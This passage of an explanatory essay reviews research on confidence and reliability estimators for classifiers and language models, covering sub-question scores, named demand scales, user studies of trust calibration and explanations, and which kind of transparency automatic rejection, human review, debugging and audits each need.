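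Sun and colleagues used PR-AUC to measure how well a score separates "yes" from "no", which is slightly different from separating right answers from wrong ones. Each regression also makes its own predictions instead of judging the language model's. PR-AUC seems to be higher for scores with many ties. GPT-5-nano gave nearly constant confidence, which can hardly rank anything, yet its PR-AUC was between 0.81 and 0.83. This may inflate the results for stated confidence, but it probably has less effect on the comparison between sub-questions and paraphrases.

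Another drawback of stated confidence was that it typically took only six different values, and a median of 58% of cases shared the most common one. A laboratory that wanted to keep 70% of predictions might find that one cut-off kept 40% and the next kept 98%. The calibrated sub-question score typically took 228 values, which gave finer control over how many predictions to keep but did not mean fewer errors. Averaged over all coverages, the selective risk was lower for stated confidence in 12 combinations and for the sub-question score in ten.

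### What the sub-questions reveal

Sun and colleagues recommend the sub-questions only when users need to know how a score came about. They illustrate this with two sentence pairs from MNLI. GPT-4o-mini gave each pair a probability of 0.85 that the second sentence did not follow from the first. It also gave both pairs a score of 0.90 on the sub-question about whether the meaning of one sentence implied the other. That sub-question had a large negative weight, which helped lower the probabilities to 0.09 and 0.13.

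The change corrected an error for one pair and created one for the other. A reader can find the sub-questions responsible and check them against the sentences, which would be impossible with ten paraphrases. But readability did not prevent the new error, and someone would have to examine the case to notice it.

The weights are less trustworthy than they look. When Sun and colleagues refitted the regression on ten different samples, only five to seven of the ten weights kept the same sign. A sub-question that counts in favour of "yes" in one sample may therefore count against it in another. Sun and colleagues also acknowledge that the reasons the language model gives for its sub-scores may differ from how it actually produced them.

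### When readable features did better

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) reports a more favourable result for readable features. GPT-4o rated how much each of 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks demands of the model on 19 named scales, such as quantitative reasoning and knowledge of the social sciences. Most scales run from 0 to 5, with a written description of each level, so a person can check a rating against the description and dispute it.

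A random forest then learned to predict from these ratings whether a given language model would answer correctly. The paper compares it with two error predictors whose features have no individual meanings. One is another random forest, which receives the average of the numerical codes for the question's words. The other is Llama 3.1 8B, a language model fine-tuned on the questions' full text. All three learned from the same marks for 15 language models. The table gives the average AUROC, weighted toward the more accurate models.

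| Test questions | Named scales | Averaged word codes | Fine-tuned language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the same tasks as the training questions | 0.839 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| From new tasks | 0.810 | 0.740 | 0.788 |
| From new benchmarks | 0.747 | 0.480 | 0.692 |

On familiar tasks, the named scales matched the fine-tuned model, and on unfamiliar ones they did better. They were also better calibrated. On new benchmarks, their probabilities differed from the observed accuracy by about 4 percentage points, compared with 12 for the fine-tuned model. Training the estimator that uses the scales took four seconds on an ordinary processor for each language model judged, while training the fine-tuned model took 300 hours on a graphics processor.

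This is good evidence that readable features need not reduce accuracy, but it doesn't isolate the effect of readability. The ratings came from GPT-4o, a much stronger model than Llama 3.1 8B, so their advantage may come from GPT-4o's knowledge. A fairer test would also ask GPT-4o for a single difficulty rating or for 19 unnamed scores. The mechanism isn't readable, because GPT-4o produces the ratings and a random forest combines them. The 15 language models all date from early 2025 or before, so the accuracy figures may not apply to current ones.

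The comparisons that hold the features fixed suggest that simplifying the last step usually reduces performance only slightly, unless the result has to be a short list of rules. The choice of features has a less predictable effect. Ten hand-written sub-questions did worse than paraphrases, while 19 carefully defined scales did as well as a network that read the full text.

### Does a confidence score help people decide?

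Even an estimator that ranks predictions perfectly is of little use to a doctor who follows the classifier when it is wrong. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, tested whether confidence scores help people follow a model when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. They asked 72 online workers to predict from census data whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. After 20 practice cases, the participants made their own prediction for each of 40 more, then chose between it and the model's. They earned five cents for a correct final answer and lost two cents for a wrong one.

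Half of the participants received a confidence score in the form "correct 8 times out of 10 on individuals similar to this one". They chose the model's answer more often when its confidence was above 80%, while the others chose it about equally often at every confidence level. The score therefore affected trust as intended but did not make the final answers more accurate.

The likely reason is that the participants couldn't improve on the model's answers when it was unsure. On their own, they were right 65% of the time, compared with 75% for the model, and they were less accurate at every level of confidence. Suppose a model is right about 55 of 100 low-confidence cases. Someone who would get 50 right loses five correct answers by overruling it every time, while a specialist who would get 70 right gains 15. A confidence score can show people when to doubt the model, but the benefit depends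 on whether they have knowledge the model lacks.

In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues replaced the confidence score with a bar chart showing how much each feature contributed to the prediction. They hoped that weak or conflicting bars would warn people about doubtful predictions. The chart had no visible effect on when people trusted the model, and accuracy was slightly but not significantly lower. Only nine people saw the chart, so the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit.

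Later studies give mixed results. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), showing people the AI's confidence led them to follow the AI more when it was right and less when it was wrong, while detailed explanations hardly changed their behaviour. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), confidence did not strongly predict whether people answering questions with AI help switched to the AI's answer. Explanations that cited specific evidence from the question increased appropriate switching by 12%.

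*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that explanations can raise people's confidence without improving their answers. Participants' accuracy rose to 49.8% when they learned the AI's answer. After they also read an explanation, they were more confident, but their accuracy was 48.8%. The researchers had told them that the AI was right about 76% of the time. The published statistics imply a sample of only about 27 participants.

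How people learn about reliability also matters. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reviews earlier experiments. In one, whether people accepted a model's answers depended more on the accuracy they observed than on the model's stated confidence. In another, cautious wording made people accept fewer answers without making them more accurate. A good reliability score should make people more doubtful about some answers and less doubtful about others, whereas a general warning only makes them more doubtful.

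### Does it help to explain the confidence?

The explanations in most of these studies are about the prediction, but a doctor may also want to know why the confidence is high or low. *Explaining Model Confidence Using Counterfactuals* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2023) tested such explanations with 180 online workers. Half worked on income predictions and half on predictions of whether employees would leave their jobs. Some participants saw examples of changes that would raise or lower the confidence, others saw the same information as a graph, and a control group saw neither.

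In one example, a model predicts with 57.8% confidence that a 63-year-old service worker earns less than $50,000. If the person were a manager, the model would make the same prediction with 30.1% confidence. Participants then picked which of three people's predictions would have the highest confidence. Those who had seen either type of explanation did significantly better than the control group and trusted the model more.

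The test shows that people could read the explanations, but it is weaker evidence that they understood the model. The example explanation lists the confidence for a service worker, a manager and a skilled specialist, and in the matching question participants choose which of those three occupations gives the highest confidence. They could find the answer in the explanation, which the control group did not get. Participants also had trouble applying the explanations to cases the examples didn't cover. One explanation showed that confidence that an employee would leave rose as daily pay fell, but one participant chose the employee with the highest pay because that figure was closest to one in the example.

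The numbers are also easy to misread. Le and colleagues define confidence as the difference between the probabilities of the two classes, so a confidence of 57.8% means probabilities of 78.9% and 21.1%. Anyone who reads 57.8% as the chance that the prediction is correct will doubt the model too much, and they won't learn what the number means from an explanation of why it is low.

Le and colleagues left the effect on decisions to future work. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, measured it with 208 participants, who judged an AI system's verdicts on eight claims. For each claim, they could use the verdict or ask for more research. One group received explanations of why the system was uncertain, such as a conflict between two documents. Another received explanations of the verdict, and a third received none. Everyone saw the system's certainty as a number and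 could open the two documents it had used.

| | Uncertainty explained | Verdict explained | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the verdict when it was correct | 71% | 76% | 73% |
| Used the verdict when it was wrong | 32% | 39% | 36% |

Neither type of explanation significantly affected these choices. Since half of the verdicts were correct, the three groups made the appropriate choice 70%, 68% and 69% of the time. Some participants found the explanations of uncertainty contradictory and confusing.

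Participants may have relied mainly on the documents, which they reported using in 68% of their decisions, more than any other source. Of the participants who received no explanation, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the other two groups. Explanations may therefore have saved some reading without changing the quality of the decisions. The result does not show what happens when people have no evidence to check, as is often the case with a reliability score.

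The meaning of the certainty figures was also unclear. The system judged one claim false with 31% certainty. If that were the chance that the verdict was right, the opposite verdict would have a 69% chance of being right, and the system should have chosen it. Warren and colleagues calculated the figure from the entropy of the model's output, which measures uncertainty on a different scale. Explanations of such a figure might work better if participants first learned how often verdicts with that figure were correct.

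### More trust can lead to worse decisions

Higher trust helps users only when the model is reliable, though many studies count it as a success. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), users who reported more trust accepted the AI's wrong answers more often, with correlations between 0.50 and 0.78 depending on the task. Those who reported less trust rejected more of its correct answers. The correlations are between group averages at each level of trust, so they overstate how well trust predicts one person's behaviour. Still, they show why the higher trust in Le and colleagues' experiment can't count as a benefit by itself.

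*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) separates three qualities of an explanation: whether it matches the model's computation, whether people find it understandable, and whether it helps them achieve their goal. Le and colleagues measured understanding, and Warren and colleagues measured decisions. The ship operators whom van der Waa and colleagues interviewed understood one measure best but preferred another, so studies also need to measure preference separately.

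An experiment on reliability estimators should therefore report how often people accept correct predictions and how often they accept wrong ones. It should also include people who know things the classifier doesn't, because even a perfect estimator may not improve the decisions of people without such knowledge. None of these experiments compared a readable estimator with an opaque one of equal accuracy, so they cannot show whether a readable mechanism leads to better decisions.

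### Which kind of transparency does each use need?

For *automatic rejection*, a laboratory needs a score that ranks predictions well and a threshold tested on labelled cases. Nobody reads the score when the system withholds a prediction, so a readable mechanism has no benefit at that moment. If an opaque estimator catches more errors, it is usually the better choice. MetaErr reasonably sets interpretability aside, whatever the problems with its results.

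For *human review*, a doctor needs to know what the score means and have something to check. "Predictions with this score are wrong 30% of the time" helps the doctor decide how much time to spend on the case, and "The creatinine level is far above those of past patients" tells them what to look at. A full account of the mechanism may be less useful to a busy doctor, but it helps to know what the estimator leaves out. Rudin points out that COMPAS leaves out how serious the current crime is, and that many judges may not know this. A judge who does know can take the crime into account without counting it twice. In the same way, a doctor who knows that an estimator leaves out a patient's medication can allow for the medication when reading the score.

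For *debugging*, developers need patterns that cover many errors and suggest a repair. They can work with rules that miss most errors, as long as those rules are accurate. They also have time to examine examples and can use information that is unavailable for a new case, such as the correct answer. If they have only an opaque score of 0.7 for each of 500 cases, they know which cases to examine but not what to fix.

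In an *audit*, someone outside the team checks whether the estimator works as its owner says and whether it treats some groups worse than others. The auditor can detect unequal error rates from labelled outcomes for each group, even if the estimator is opaque. To establish which features caused a particular rejection, the auditor also needs to know how the estimator works and have a record of its inputs.

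An after-the-fact explanation is a poor substitute for the mechanism in an audit. Rudin describes how the news organisation ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a linear model that included race, then accused COMPAS of depending on race. Age and criminal history are correlated with race in these data, so an approximation can use race even if the original program doesn't. According to Rudin, COMPAS may not depend on race beyond those correlations, but outsiders can't check because the program is secret. An auditor who approximated a hospital's reliability estimator could likewise blame a patient's postcode when the estimator had used the age of the scanner at the local clinic.
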